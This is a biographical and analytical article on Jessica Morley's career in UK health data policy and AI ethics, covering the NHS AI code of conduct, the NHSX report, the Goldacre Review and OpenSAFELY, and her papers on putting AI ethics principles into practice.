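# Jessica Morley: career and work in health data policy and AI ethics

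## Education and posts from the NHS to Yale

Jessica (Jess) Morley is a British researcher on the ethics and governance of health data and artificial intelligence (AI). Most of her work concerns the National Health Service (NHS), the UK's publicly funded health system, and the conditions under which it could use AI in patient care without harming patients or wasting public money. As a civil servant, she advised the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), the ministry responsible for health policy in England, and then NHSX, a temporary unit that the government set up in 2019 to lead digital, data and technology policy for the NHS. She also worked as an academic at the University of Oxford until 2023, and has been at Yale University since January 2024.

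Health policymakers have reason to read Morley's work because she has done their job. She was lead researcher on the Goldacre Review, a government-commissioned study of how analysts use NHS data. By April 2025 she also had more than 15 papers as first author, according to *Panel member biographies*, published by the National Data Guardian, an official adviser on health data whose panel she sits on. Much of this writing is about the records, staff and rules of the NHS, where she worked before she began to study it.

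### Oxford and the first health service jobs

Morley started at Oxford in 2009 and took a BA in geography at St Anne's College. The Bennett Institute, a later employer, lists the degree in *Jess Morley*. Her interest in technology dates from her undergraduate years. In BMJ Future Health's *Jessica Morley*, a speaker biography written in about 2019, she recalls that her 2012 undergraduate thesis was on the social impact of digital technologies.

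In the autumn of 2012 Morley became an analyst at her local clinical commissioning group, one of the NHS bodies that then planned and paid for care in each area. According to the preface to her doctoral thesis, *On Designing an Algorithmically Enhanced NHS* (2023), six weeks of work turned into six years, and by 2018 she was a technology adviser specialising in AI at the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC). She calls the route between the two jobs "long and rather convoluted".

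She probably left the NHS for a while. The only month-by-month list of her jobs is *Jessica Rose Morley*, an online CV in her name. It is an unfinished draft that still contains the template's placeholder text, so only its dates are useful, and they need caution. It lists her at the commissioning group in Richmond from November 2012 to June 2014, then at two market research firms, Mintel and Mapa, until July 2017, and only then at DHSC. If these dates are right, her two periods in the health service and the ministry add up to a little over four years. She gives higher totals herself, six years in her thesis and "about five years" in a later interview, but she seems to have counted loosely from 2012.

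Her dates at NHSX need a similar correction. In a January 2025 podcast interview, Global Perspectives on Digital Health's *Making Ethics Actionable*, she dates her time there as "AI subject matter expert" to 2018 and 2019, but NHSX did not exist in 2018. She began a master's degree in October 2018, and an author page from her time as a master's student, NHS England's *Posts by Jess Morley*, still lists her as a technology adviser to DHSC. The draft CV gives April 2019 for her move to NHSX and January 2020 for her departure, which fits the unit's history better. She most likely did much the same work throughout, first under the ministry's name and then under the new unit's. That work included a code of conduct for companies selling data-driven health technology and an NHSX report on AI.

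### Why she left government

Morley says she did not seek the AI job. She could write a line of analytic code with a lot of help from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and in a civil service of policy generalists that was enough to make her an "expert" (her quotation marks). The work grew after failures such as the agreement under which the Royal Free, a London hospital, shared patient data with Google's AI company DeepMind. Morley calls that agreement illegal.

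The size of the decisions unsettled Morley. She remembers a request to redesign the regulatory framework for AI within six months, when she did not think she or the department understood the technology well enough to do it. Ministers wanted AI in the health service quickly. The companies selling it had different aims from the officials they dealt with and more technical skill, so the department was open to manipulation.

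Morley feared that the NHS might either try AI, fail, lose faith in the technology and abandon it, or rush in AI that was not necessarily the most useful kind, harm patients and lose the public's trust. Either outcome would waste public money and lose the good that better-chosen tools could have done. She writes that she went back to university to help the NHS avoid both.

In the podcast, Morley makes the same main point and includes herself in the criticism. She had looked for someone who could explain both how to make the most of the technology and what to worry about, but found no one. The podcast also gives a different account of her departure, in which she enrolled before resigning. She planned to take a master's degree part-time over two years and keep her government job, but she left the civil service partway through, in 2020. Her worry about expertise therefore explains why she started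 studying, but it explains less well why she left when she did. In the podcast she ties her departure to the year the pandemic began, while the draft CV has her leaving NHSX two months before March, when she says the pandemic arrived.

Both accounts are hers, and she gave them at least three years after leaving. Neither covers how the department saw the six-month request or how much of a redesign it had in mind.

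### Floridi, Taddeo and the Digital Ethics Lab

Morley took her master's in the social science of the internet at the Oxford Internet Institute, a university department that studies the internet's effects on society. She was there for the degree from October 2018 to August 2020, according to the institute's record, *Jess Morley*. There she met Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher who was then Oxford's professor of philosophy and ethics of information. He also directed the institute's Digital Ethics Lab, according to *Floridi Luciano*, a member page from INSEIT, a scholarly society for information ethics. Morley joined the lab as a research assistant while still advising DHSC, and soon began publishing with Floridi. He later supervised her doctorate with Mariarosaria Taddeo, another Oxford professor and deputy director of its Digital Governance Lab. Morley writes that nobody has influenced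 her thinking more than Floridi, and she credits Taddeo with a gift for asking the exact question that sharpens an argument.

Two ideas from this circle recur in her later work. One is a set of five principles for judging an AI system: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four are the standard principles of medical ethics, which may be part of their appeal to someone writing for a health service. In the podcast, Morley defined beneficence as doing good, non-maleficence as doing no harm, and autonomy as protecting each person's right to determine their own life. She calls explicability "explainability" and defined it as whether people can understand what an algorithm is doing.

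Morley finds justice the most difficult concept. Some people take it to mean diversity and others fairness, which she says has more than 33 definitions. In health, she says, justice usually comes down to equality and equity, which can diverge. Equality means giving everyone the same access, while equity means giving people what they need to reach the same outcome, which may mean giving some of them more. A booking app that works identically for every patient could provide equality but not equity if some patients cannot use a smartphone.

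She ranks accountability and transparency below the five. Accountability determines who is to blame when something goes wrong, and transparency makes that possible by showing who made which decision. She also borrows a comparison from Floridi to explain why anyone who already obeys the law should bother with ethics: law is the rules of the game, and ethics is how you win. The comparison suits companies because it presents ethics as a way to avoid expensive failures, but it is less helpful when the ethical choice simply costs money.

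The other idea is the dual advantage, a term that Morley credits to a 2018 paper by Floridi and colleagues. It means gaining a technology's benefits while preventing its harms. A health service fails to do this if it refuses AI for fear of harm, because patients lose the benefit, or if it installs AI first and looks for the harms later. Morley had feared both outcomes at DHSC, and the term gave her a single name for avoiding them. It describes a goal but gives no rule for cases where more benefit means more risk.

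### The DataLab and the doctorate

Morley moved from the civil service to Oxford's DataLab, now the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science. The group, led by the doctor and researcher Ben Goldacre, builds tools for analysing health records and studies how the NHS uses its data. According to the podcast, she left the civil service in 2020 and then started at Oxford, but the draft CV dates her start to October 2019, three months before she left NHSX. These accounts could both be true if she began part-time. She was already dividing her weeks between a job and a degree, but no other source confirms the earlier date. The end date is firmer because she declares in her own entry in the National Data Guardian's *NDG Panel Register of Interests 2025* (2025) that she belonged to the institute until April 2023.

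Her title there changed too. The Oxford Internet Institute lists her as policy lead of the DataLab, and the group still used that title after it became the Bennett Institute. The 2025 panel biography calls her the Bennett Institute's director of policy. The draft CV uses a version of the senior title, "Director of Policy Research", for the whole period from 2019, which cannot be right if the Bennett Institute's own page is correct. She was probably policy lead first and director later, though none of these biographies gives a date for the change.

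The Mohn-Westlake Foundation, a charity, supported Morley's health data policy work in these years, according to her contributor's note in *The Oxford Scientist*, a student science magazine. The pandemic shaped most of this work. The group built OpenSAFELY, a secure platform for analysing patient records, and Morley co-authored many of the COVID-19 studies that used it. She writes that these studies taught her that models that identify who is most at risk from a disease can save lives, and that the NHS did not yet know how to move such models smoothly from research into clinics.

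She took up that problem in her doctorate (DPhil) at Oxford, which she began in October 2020, two months after finishing her master's. Wellcome, a British charitable foundation that funds health research, supported her with a studentship. The award notice, *Designing an Algorithmically Enhanced National Health Service*, describes a plan for four case studies of AI in the NHS, from which she would draw a framework for introducing it safely, effectively and ethically. For two and a half years of her doctorate she was also the policy head of a research group, and during that time she helped to write the Goldacre Review.

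Sources give different dates for the end of Morley's doctorate. Her thesis is dated Michaelmas 2023, Oxford's autumn term, and the draft CV gives November 2023. The Oxford Internet Institute lists her as a student until December, and Morley says in the podcast that she finished in January 2024. These dates need not conflict, because a thesis usually goes through submission, examination and corrections. If only one year is given, 2023 is better supported.

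### Yale and the National Data Guardian

She moved to Yale immediately, again through Floridi, who had left Oxford to found Yale's Digital Ethics Center. In April 2023, his *Jobs at Yale* (2023) advertised for researchers to join the centre, which he described as newly established, and study the governance of digital technologies and their ethical, legal and social implications. The centre started small, with five researchers, three international fellows and two undergraduate assistants besides its director, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher*. Its stated aim, to enhance the benefits of digital innovation "while mitigating their risks and shortcomings", restates the dual advantage.

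Morley joined as a postdoctoral researcher and was still one in January 2025, when she corrected the podcast's host for introducing her as a professor. By then her work had expanded beyond the NHS. In November 2024 she helped Floridi run a symposium on AI and global health at the Fondazione Giorgio Cini, a cultural foundation in Venice. The foundation's book from the symposium, *Global Health in the Age of AI*, came out in April 2026. Morley is first author of its main chapter, which she wrote with 24 others from universities and hospitals on several continents. She also wrote the second chapter with Floridi.

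She has kept a formal role in English health policy from the United States. She joined the panel of the National Data Guardian in June 2024, according to the office's *Annual report 2024-25* (2025). The Guardian independently advises the government and the health and social care system in England on the use of confidential patient data. The post has its legal basis in a 2018 Act of Parliament, and Nicola Byrne, a psychiatrist, has held it since 2021. The Guardian is not a regulator and cannot investigate patients' complaints, according to the office's *About us*. The office can issue guidance, review government and NHS data programmes, and maintain the Caldicott Principles, a set of good-practice rules for handling patient information that dates from 1997.

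The Guardian chooses the panel members herself, and the National Data Guardian's *NDG's Panel* (2024) describes their task as giving formal advice at meetings every two months. The meetings are online, so someone with a full-time job in Connecticut can be a member. The panel's work is close to Morley's own research, and in 2024-25 it included guidance on AI software that drafts consultation notes, the use of AI in national screening programmes, and reform of the scheme that lets patients opt out of sharing their data. The annual report does not record which member advised on what, so Morley's influence is hard to judge.

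Her title at Yale has since changed, and as of the end of October 2026 she is an associate research scientist. Ahead of a conference in July 2025, the trade news site Digital Health still described her as a postdoctoral researcher in *Jessica Morley and Joe Zhang to speak on AI at Summer Schools*. In May 2026, Pye reported her talk to a Royal College of Physicians conference in *Resident doctors should embrace AI 'but steer it,' says leading expert* (2026), and called her both a senior lecturer and an associate research scientist at the Digital Ethics Center. The second title is better supported, because BMJ Future Health also uses it in *How we make sure AI in healthcare serves the public good*, a notice dated 30 October 2026 for a keynote she was to give. The Guardian's website still listed her as a postdoctoral researcher in June 2026, but that listing was probably out of date.

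## Policy work for the UK government on AI and health data

The main documents from Morley's government work are a code of conduct for companies selling data-driven technology to the NHS, an NHSX report on AI, and the Goldacre Review of health data. Such publications are good evidence of what a government wanted suppliers and the public to read and whose names it put on the cover, but weaker evidence of who wrote a given sentence. A minister can also welcome a recommendation without carrying it out.

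### The code of conduct

Lord O'Shaughnessy, then a health minister, announced the code at an NHS conference in September 2018. According to the government's launch notice, *New guidance to help NHS patients benefit from digital technology*, the code was meant to protect patient data and make sure the NHS used only the best technologies. The department revised it in February 2019. In its press release, the department called the result a new code, but it had mainly shortened and reordered the principles, as the technology lawyers' association SCL pointed out in *Updated Code of Conduct for use of AI in NHS systems published*.

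The revised code has ten principles. Most restate existing law or NHS guidance: suppliers should understand their users, handle data properly, admit its limitations, use open standards and build in security. Three were new, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the NHSX report that Morley edited with her colleague Indra Joshi. Under principle 7, suppliers should show what type of algorithm the product uses, how they examined its ethics, how they will validate its performance and how it will fit into care. Under principle 8 they should produce evidence that the product works and is worth the money, and under principle 10 they should define their commercial strategy.

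The first version of the code was a working document that AI suppliers could follow voluntarily, though the government said it would look to enforce the standards later, according to Out-Law's *Code on data-driven health technologies developed in the UK*. The NHS had some leverage as a buyer, since the code set out what the NHS looked for in a product. Professor Carol Dezateux, who chaired the Academy of Medical Sciences' project on data-driven technologies, thought the code should go further on patients. Its first principle was to understand user needs, but she argued in the Academy's *Response to code of conduct for data driven health and care technology* that patients and the public must also be active partners in developing the technology.

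The code lasted a little over two years. In January 2021, after Morley had left government, DHSC updated it as a guide to good practice with twelve principles, according to Covington's *UK's Department of Health and Social Care publishes updated guidance* (2021). The guide kept the demand for evidence, and NICE, the body that assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, links its evidence standards for digital health products to principle 11.

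It is unclear how much of the code Morley wrote. She and Joshi are credited with the NHSX report's section about the code, but that doesn't establish that they wrote the code itself. Her work on making it usable is better documented. With Joshi and four others, she wrote the report's guidance on principle 7, which breaks the one-sentence principle into a series of tasks for developers. They list everyone the tool could affect, record what each group values or fears, and work out how the tool would affect those interests. They then document the data and the algorithm, submit the tool for outside validation, study its effect on connected services, explain its outputs to clinicians and patients, and justify how they decided that the use was acceptable. Morley and five others also wrote a plan for an online workbook in which developers would answer questions on each principle and compare their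 answers with those of other developers.

### The NHSX report and its survey of developers

The government report *Artificial Intelligence: How to get it right* came out in October 2019, with bylines on nearly every part. Morley is first author of the chapter on the state of the market and of the introduction to the governance chapter, which she wrote with her future supervisors Floridi and Taddeo and three others. They argue that regulation sets out what developers can and cannot do, but that in health care somebody also has to ask whether developers should do what is allowed.

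The market chapter draws on an international scan of products and a survey of UK developers. The scan was done by the Innovation Observatory of the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public research funder. The chapter's text says the scan found 132 AI products for diagnosis or screening, covering 70 conditions, and that 45 of the products had European marketing authorisation. A chart in the same chapter shows 137 products, 40 of them authorised. The survey ran for four weeks in May and June 2019 and covered 112 products. Developers thought 34 of these were likely to be ready for use at scale within a year, and 100 within five years.

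The survey also included questions about ethics and testing. The report's web version shows percentage signs beside the answers, but the rows add up to 111 or 112, so the figures are almost certainly numbers of products.

| Question to developers | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you assessed possible bias in your data? | 81 | 14 | 17 |
| Have you considered whether the system is fair? | 84 | 13 | 15 |
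| Have you built explainability into the design? | 83 | 9 | 19 |
| Are you making the reasons for outputs understandable to everyone affected? | 96 | 5 | 11 |
| Will you seek separate data for testing? | 71 | 23 | 18 |
| Will you seek separate data for validation? | 76 | 21 | 15 |

About three-quarters of developers' answers on fairness and explainability were yes, but these were self-reports, and it is easy to claim to have considered fairness. Their answers about specific steps were less reassuring. Only about half had sought ethical approval at the start of development. Half did not intend to seek the CE mark that certifies a medical device, usually because they thought it did not apply to them. Fewer than two-thirds planned to get separate data for testing, although a system tested on the data it learned from tends to look better than it is. Most did not know what commercial arrangement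 gave them access to their data.

The most awkward result for the department was that almost a third of respondents were not following its own code or were not sure whether they were. The main reason they gave was that they had not known it existed. Joshi and Morley responded that NHSX would have to make compliance an explicit expectation in funding applications, though that would leave out companies that did not apply for public money.

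In another chapter, Eleonora Harwich and Claudia Martinez mapped the rules using 40 interviews and three workshops. They found that five regulators and four other statutory bodies were involved, but nobody was responsible for the whole process. No regulator directly oversaw the quality of the data that developers used to train algorithms, so no one had the job of preventing bias.

The report's recommendations cover leadership and public dialogue, skills, access to data, support for adoption, and international work. Much of this was to go through a new NHS AI Lab, for which ministers had already announced £250 million. The editors said the report set out the reasons for creating the lab, so it was unlikely to conclude that the money would do more good elsewhere. However, the ministers admitted in their foreword that much of the NHS was locked into ageing technology that struggled to install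 the latest update.

In November 2019, a month after the report, Morley published an open letter in *The Lancet Digital Health*, a medical journal, about public trust. Trust was also central to her next government project, which dealt with the patient records that the algorithms rely on.

### The Goldacre Review

In February 2021 the health secretary commissioned Ben Goldacre to lead an independent review of how researchers and analysts use NHS data. Goldacre and Morley (2022) wrote the resulting report, *Better, Broader, Safer*, which runs to more than 200 pages. They spoke to over 300 people in more than 200 interviews, held eight focus groups and received over 100 written submissions. Their interviewees included drug companies, the American data company Palantir, and Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian.

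The Review contains 185 recommendations. Its executive summary condenses them into 30 under six headings: platforms and security, open working, data curation, NHS analysts, governance, and strategy. Morley counts seven areas in a blog post for her institute, *Goldacre Review outlines how to achieve better, broader, and safer use*, because the full text has separate chapters on privacy and on secure platforms.

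Two recent failures made the Review urgent. The first wave of COVID-19 had ended before any cases appeared in the slow data extracts that researchers normally used. In 2021, the NHS tried to collect the coded GP records of everyone in England who had not opted out and pass them on to many users. It suspended the programme that July amid objections from doctors and the public, and an estimated 1.5 million people opted out.

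The plan relied on pseudonymisation, which means replacing each patient's name, address and other direct identifiers with a code. Goldacre and Morley argue that this protects patients from little more than an analyst accidentally noticing a familiar name. A colleague or another parent at her children's school may know a woman's approximate age, where she lives and when her children were born. That is often enough to pick out her record, which also contains everything else her doctors have written down.

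The danger grows with the size of the dataset. If someone finds a single match in a 5% sample of the population, the other 95% may include 19 more people who match, so the match alone gives only about 5% confidence that they have found the right person. In a dataset covering everyone, a single match is certain to be the right person. A small sample is still not safe, because an intruder may already know that the target's combination of details is unique.

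Some academics told the reviewers that such attacks were theoretical or vanishingly rare. Goldacre and Morley replied with cases of staff looking up former partners, colleagues and celebrities in NHS records. Those cases show that people misuse records they can open, but they are weaker evidence that researchers re-identify patients from pseudonymised data. The Review does not settle whether any medical researcher has ever done this. Its argument depends more on how bad a leak would be and how many more people the NHS wanted to give access to the data.

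### How a trusted research environment works

Goldacre and Morley proposed keeping the records in trusted research environments (TREs) instead of sending them out. A TRE is a secure system where analysts work on the data and take away only their results. The Office for National Statistics had handled census data this way for years. The Review's other main example is OpenSAFELY, which in 2022 was running analyses across the GP records of 58 million patients, linked to hospital, vaccination and death records.

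Suppose an analyst wants to know how well the NHS treats people with diabetes. Under the old system, the analyst would apply for a pseudonymised copy of the records and work on it elsewhere, where the NHS could no longer see what happened to it. With OpenSAFELY the work goes as follows:

1. The patient records stay in the data centres of TPP and EMIS, the companies that already store them for GPs.
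2. The analyst writes code that defines who counts as having diabetes. This is harder than it sounds. GP records have no single yes-or-no entry for the disease, as Goldacre told MPs in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), so the definition has to combine diagnoses, prescriptions and blood tests.
3. OpenSAFELY generates dummy data in the same format as the real records, and the analyst uses it to write and test the rest of the analysis.
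4. The finished code runs on the real records inside the data centres. The analyst never has to handle them.
5. Before tables or graphs leave a TRE, checkers look for anything that could identify a patient, such as a table cell that describes only one person.
6. OpenSAFELY publishes a log of activity as it happens, and releases the analyst's code when the results come out, so that others can check it or reuse the definition of diabetes.

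The last step saves work as well as protecting privacy. Goldacre and Morley cite an estimate that preparing the data takes 80% of the effort in a project using NHS records. Teams across the country were repeating this work without sharing it.

In many other TREs, analysts log in to a remote desktop and see the data in familiar software. This is easier for them but makes misuse harder to detect. According to the Review, logs of mouse movements and keystrokes give only a rough record of what an analyst did. Goldacre and Morley wanted the NHS to keep both kinds of TRE, but to have no more than three national ones. More would duplicate costs and risks, while a single one could monopolise access or fail.

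The remaining recommendations deal mostly with people and procedures. NHS analysts had no head of profession and no clear career path, and often had to become managers to be promoted. Goldacre and Morley proposed a national analyst service with realistic salaries and an open college for training. They wanted publicly funded analysts to share their code, and researchers to fill in one common form for approvals. They also wanted to stop 160 hospital trusts and 6,500 GP practices from each making separate decisions about access to data.

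### Who did what

Goldacre chaired the Review, signed its foreword and presented it to MPs. The other two members of the team were Morley, whose title was researcher, and a civil servant who ran the secretariat. The official citation credits the whole document to Goldacre and Morley, whereas the NHSX report had separate bylines. Morley clearly did a large share of the work, but nobody outside the team can tell which recommendations came from her.

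The University of Oxford created OpenSAFELY with NHS England, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, TPP and EMIS. Engineers built the software, while Morley worked on the research and policy around it.

The overlap is also a conflict of interest, since Goldacre and Morley worked for the institute behind one of the Review's two model platforms. Goldacre declared OpenSAFELY among his interests, and the Review recommends open competition for funding so that money does not automatically go to favoured organisations. The government had reached a similar view before the Review was published. In August 2021, DHSC told GPs that their data would be accessible only in a TRE, and named OpenSAFELY and the statistics office's system as models. Goldacre and Morley describe this as an early recommendation that became policy, but the public objections that summer probably did at least as much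 to bring it about.

### Reception

Health Data Research UK, a national research institute, welcomed the government's focus on better use of data in *Health Data Research UK's response to the publication of the Goldacre Review* (2022). The privacy campaign group medConfidential, which had sent the reviewers written evidence, examined the Review more closely in *The first Goldacre Review*. The group calls the Review a road map and endorses its case for open code and trusted research environments (TREs), but disagrees with it on several points.

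Goldacre and Morley wrote that there was no new privacy emergency and no need to switch off existing systems at once, which medConfidential called an unevidenced assertion. Goldacre and Morley were cautious because, after an earlier GP data scheme collapsed in 2013, the NHS had suspended or delayed unrelated research data with no plan to replace it. But the campaigners had a point, since Goldacre and Morley had just spent several pages explaining how easily someone could identify patients in the data already in circulation.

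The group also thought the Review had misunderstood commercial deals. Goldacre and Morley advised the NHS to avoid exclusive agreements, but companies seldom need exclusive access to data, which many of them can use at once, and instead want exclusive control of what they learn from it. The Review partly addresses this by recommending that the NHS negotiate co-ownership of commercial innovations that come from its data. It contains much less about how a hospital with few commercial lawyers would get such terms.

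On approvals, medConfidential warned that a one-stop shop would appeal to people who wanted weaker oversight. In its view, a GP's power to withdraw data keeps national bodies accountable. The Review would pool that power, which is a real drawback of the proposal. Goldacre and Morley argue that 6,500 practices cannot each assess complex requests properly, and that public logs would make misuse visible to everyone.

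The group's greatest doubt was whether NHS England would deliver any of this. It expected the organisation to prefer a closed platform from Palantir. It also complained that NHS England was putting off decisions about OpenSAFELY, which then ran under special pandemic powers, until it had settled that purchase.

### The government's response and progress by 2026

The government responded formally to the Review in June 2022 with a data strategy called *Data Saves Lives*. *Better broader safer uses of data help data saves lives* (2022), from Morley's colleagues at the Bennett Institute, calls the strategy excellent and praises it for going into technical detail. Because the strategy adopted advice from the institute's own director, this praise mainly confirms that ministers had accepted the Review's direction.

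Funding had come even earlier. In April 2022, Morley wrote of a £200 million investment in TREs, but Sajid Javid, then health secretary, described it in his introduction to the Review as up to £200 million for both TREs and digitally enabled clinical trials.

Results came more slowly. In May 2022 Goldacre told MPs that a few pioneering teams, if generously funded, could in two years put the NHS in a position to transform how the whole country used health data. Almost four years later, in Digital Health's *Ben Goldacre* (2026), he said that the NHS had adopted trusted research environments as policy, needlessly renamed them secure data environments and invested heavily in them, but now had "a delivery problem". He was saddest about the lack of progress on the analyst workforce. He also proposed an audit of each environment's spending and output, which suggests that no adequate public account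 existed.

Goldacre is assessing what happened to his own advice, and he runs a platform that stands to gain if other platforms disappoint. Still, his account fits the Review's warning that buying technology would achieve little without skilled people to build and use it. Goldacre and Morley had estimated that the platforms and workforce together would cost less than digitising one hospital, and by 2026 lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

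The clearest advance was OpenSAFELY, which analysts and researchers could use by March 2026 to study whole-population GP data on subjects other than COVID-19. Goldacre said this was the first time anyone had made such data available for the entire population, and that the medical professions and privacy campaigners supported it. He was less sure that people would use it. He said some in the NHS blame a lack of data for work they have not done, "and then they get access to that data, and nothing happens".

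## Reviews and surveys on putting AI ethics principles into practice

The NHS code's one-sentence principle on ethics did not give developers the practical guidance they needed, and developers outside the health service had the same problem. In the three years to mid-2019, companies, governments and universities published more than 70 sets of ethical principles for AI. They mostly agreed, and nearly everything in them fitted the five principles that Floridi's group used. Even a Beijing academy backed by the Chinese government issued a similar list. But developers who accepted these principles still had little help in deciding what to change in a product. In one survey of technology workers, 79% said they wanted practical resources for dealing with ethical questions.

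Morley wrote three papers on this problem between 2019 and 2021, all with Floridi and with staff of Digital Catapult, a UK agency that helps start-ups use new technology. She then applied the same kind of analysis to health care.

### The 2019 search for tools

An earlier interview study at five companies had found developers who knew that ethics mattered but whose employers gave them no tools for it. Morley, Floridi and their co-authors, Libby Kinsey and Anat Elhalal of Digital Catapult, suspected that the tools existed but had not reached companies, so they set out to find them. Their paper, *From What to How*, came out as a preprint in 2019 and as a journal article in 2020.

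They searched a database of peer-reviewed research, a preprint server, an index of philosophy papers and Google. The first searches ran in February 2019, and weekly alerts brought in new work until mid-July. From more than 1,000 results they kept those that were relevant, that developers could act on and that applied across industries. This left 425 sources, which include theoretical works as well as tools. The team added some of the theoretical works after a reviewer suggested a philosophical framing.

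The team then sorted what they had found into a grid, with the five principles as rows and seven stages of development as columns. The stages, adapted from the UK data protection regulator's plans for auditing AI, are making the business case, design, obtaining data, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. A principle such as non-maleficence is too broad to match to a piece of software, so the team first broke each one into requirements, following guidelines from a European Commission expert group. Non-maleficence became seven requirements, including security, accuracy, privacy and a fallback plan for when the system fails.

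The cell where non-maleficence meets obtaining data, for example, applies to a developer who is collecting personal records to train a model and doesn't want to expose the people in them. The relevant requirement is privacy, and the cell contains a data minimiser, a program that processes the records before anyone discloses them and passes on only what the model needs. If the model needs to know whether somebody is over 65, a minimiser could pass on a yes or no and hold back the date of birth. The developer can use this tool straight away, but it doesn't help her decide whether an age limit is fair, which belongs in the justice row, or whether anyone needs the model at all, which belongs under beneficence.

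Non-maleficence was the best-covered principle in one respect, since it had tools for every stage, but four of the seven examples that Morley and her co-authors give for it deal with privacy. The deployment example is a list of questions for lawyers and campaigners, rather than developers, to ask when a public body is thinking of buying an automated system.

The largest group of tools addressed explicability at the testing stage. Many of these are statistical methods, such as LIME and SHAP, that estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Morley and colleagues thought developers had concentrated on explanation because it looks like a problem that mathematics can solve. They doubted that the results explain much to the person affected. They were also wary of counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision. A lender whose system turned down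 a mortgage applicant because of her gender could truthfully tell her that a higher income would have changed the result, without revealing the real reason.

The rest of the grid had few tools. Nearly all the tools for beneficence were for the planning stages, and the deployment column was almost empty. Few tools helped developers assess a system's effects on individuals, and even fewer helped them assess its effects on society. Most tools came with little advice on how to use them, and the software often required considerable skill.

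Some of the empty cells may result from how the team searched. Of the 15 terms they used in the main databases, three were "privacy", "data protection" and "data minimisation", and none referred to autonomy or well-being. They searched for those two subjects only in the philosophy index, which is unlikely to list software. They also left out tools made for a single industry, so the grid is a poor guide to what was available to someone building hospital software. They acknowledged that they had certainly missed many tools, including ones that companies keep private.

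Morley and her co-authors didn't want developers to work through the grid box by box. They drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people arrive at legitimate norms by hearing each other's reasons and reconsidering their own. On this view, a tool is useful because it prompts discussion of a design decision and leaves a record of the discussion. The idea is attractive, but it depends on who takes part, and they admitted that the tools might only help people who already had the loudest voices.

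### Ethics as a Service

Two years later the team was more pessimistic. In *Ethics as a service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) concluded that almost every existing tool was either too flexible or too strict. A flexible tool lets a company pick whichever definition of fairness suits the product it has already built, while a strict one applies the same standard to a school and a hospital, even where people reasonably disagree about what is right. They added that many tools identify a problem, such as a biased dataset, without helping to fix it, and that companies tend to treat an ethics check as a one-time test.

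Their answer, Ethics as a Service, borrows from cloud computing, in which customers rent computing services over the internet. Some customers rent finished software and can change very little. Others rent only servers and storage and control everything that runs on them. A platform is between the two: the provider supplies the foundations, and customers build their own applications on them. Ethics as a Service follows the platform model. An independent, multidisciplinary board supplies the foundations, and the company's developers do the work that depends on knowing the product.

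| Task | Company does everything (too flexible) | Ethics as a Service | Outside body does everything (too strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the ethical code | Company | Board | Outside body |
| Define each principle for the product | Company | Company, using the board's process | Outside body |
| Decide which tools are acceptable | Company | Board | Outside body |
| Choose tools for the product | Company | Company, from the board's list | Outside body |
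| Review the product during its life | Company | Company | Outside body |
| Audit the system and its social impact | Company | Board | Outside body |

The review happens three times. Developers ask first whether they are building the right system, then whether they are building it the right way, and after launch whether it still works as it should. They must publish an account of how they followed the process and who made each decision. The board negotiates the code with the people the company's products may affect, and audits the company's conduct as well as its software.

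This seems to largely solve the strictness problem, at least in theory, because a hospital supplier and a school supplier could share a code but define fairness differently. The flexibility problem is harder. The board is supposed to offer developers a choice of tools that are proven to work, but according to the same paper, there is little evidence that any of the tools make AI systems easier to govern, so a board that insisted on proof might have to start with a very short list.

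### Mittelstadt's objection

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, had made a broader objection in his 2019 article *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. He argued that principles work reasonably well in medicine because doctors share the aim of helping the patient, belong to an old profession with its own norms, have tested ways of turning principles into practice, and can lose their licence. None of this is true of AI developers, so agreement on a list of principles may only hide their disagreements.

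Morley and her co-authors cite Mittelstadt for the narrower charge that principles are too vague to use. They reply that principles are like a constitution, which nobody faults for failing to regulate medical appliances because more detailed laws do that. This addresses the vagueness, but courts enforce a constitution, and Mittelstadt says AI lacks that kind of accountability. Morley and her co-authors also take encouragement from medical ethics, where people have put abstract principles into practice, but Mittelstadt disputes that comparison.

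Ethics as a Service partly answers his criticism. It gives developers a repeatable method and gives outsiders a role in checking it. The process is meant to include a way of closing down a system that breaches the code. However, the proposal does not require companies to appoint a board, and those that most need one are probably the least likely to want one. It also leaves developers' duties to their employers unchanged.

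Digital Catapult was running a partial trial of the model when the paper came out, with an ethics framework, consultations and an independent board. Floridi chaired the board, three of the co-authors worked for Digital Catapult, and the agency paid for part of Morley's work. Morley and colleagues disclosed all this and said that whether the model worked in practice was "yet to be seen".

### Asking developers

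Both papers assumed that developers wanted to act ethically and lacked only the means. In *Operationalising AI ethics* (2021), Morley, Kinsey and colleagues checked that assumption with an online survey and six interviews. Morley wrote the survey, designed the interviews and drafted the paper. The team shared the survey on social media and mailing lists and received 54 responses, including 15 from people at start-ups and 10 from the public sector.

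Of the respondents, 91% considered it very important to design AI products ethically, but their idea of what that meant was narrow. Asked which principles their company claimed to follow, 41% chose privacy and security, which the law already covers, and only 7% chose autonomy or solidarity. Interviewees kept defining ethical AI as unbiased AI. One described the wish to do the right thing and added, "we just don't know what that is or how to do it".

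Respondents wanted more practical help than they had. About 28% said that ethical design specifications would be useful, compared with 13% who had used them. The gap was much smaller for codes of conduct, which about 20% had and 24% wanted. Only 6% had used an outside ethics audit. Several interviewees said they would prefer enforceable standards, and some suggested requiring AI companies to insure themselves against ethical harms.

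Responsibility was another weak point. About a quarter of respondents thought everyone involved in a product should be responsible for its ethics, and only 13% gave any of that responsibility to executives. Survey respondents said they felt fairly comfortable raising concerns, but interviewees said the opposite, and several feared retaliation. It is hard to know which group was more candid, but people may find it easier to admit their fears to an interviewer than on a form about their own behaviour.

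Added cost was the most common perceived disadvantage of ethical design, though only 17 of the 54 survey respondents reported it, and most of those 17 also thought ethical design improved consumers' trust. Both survey respondents and interviewees found the extra time and money hard to justify without a clear return.

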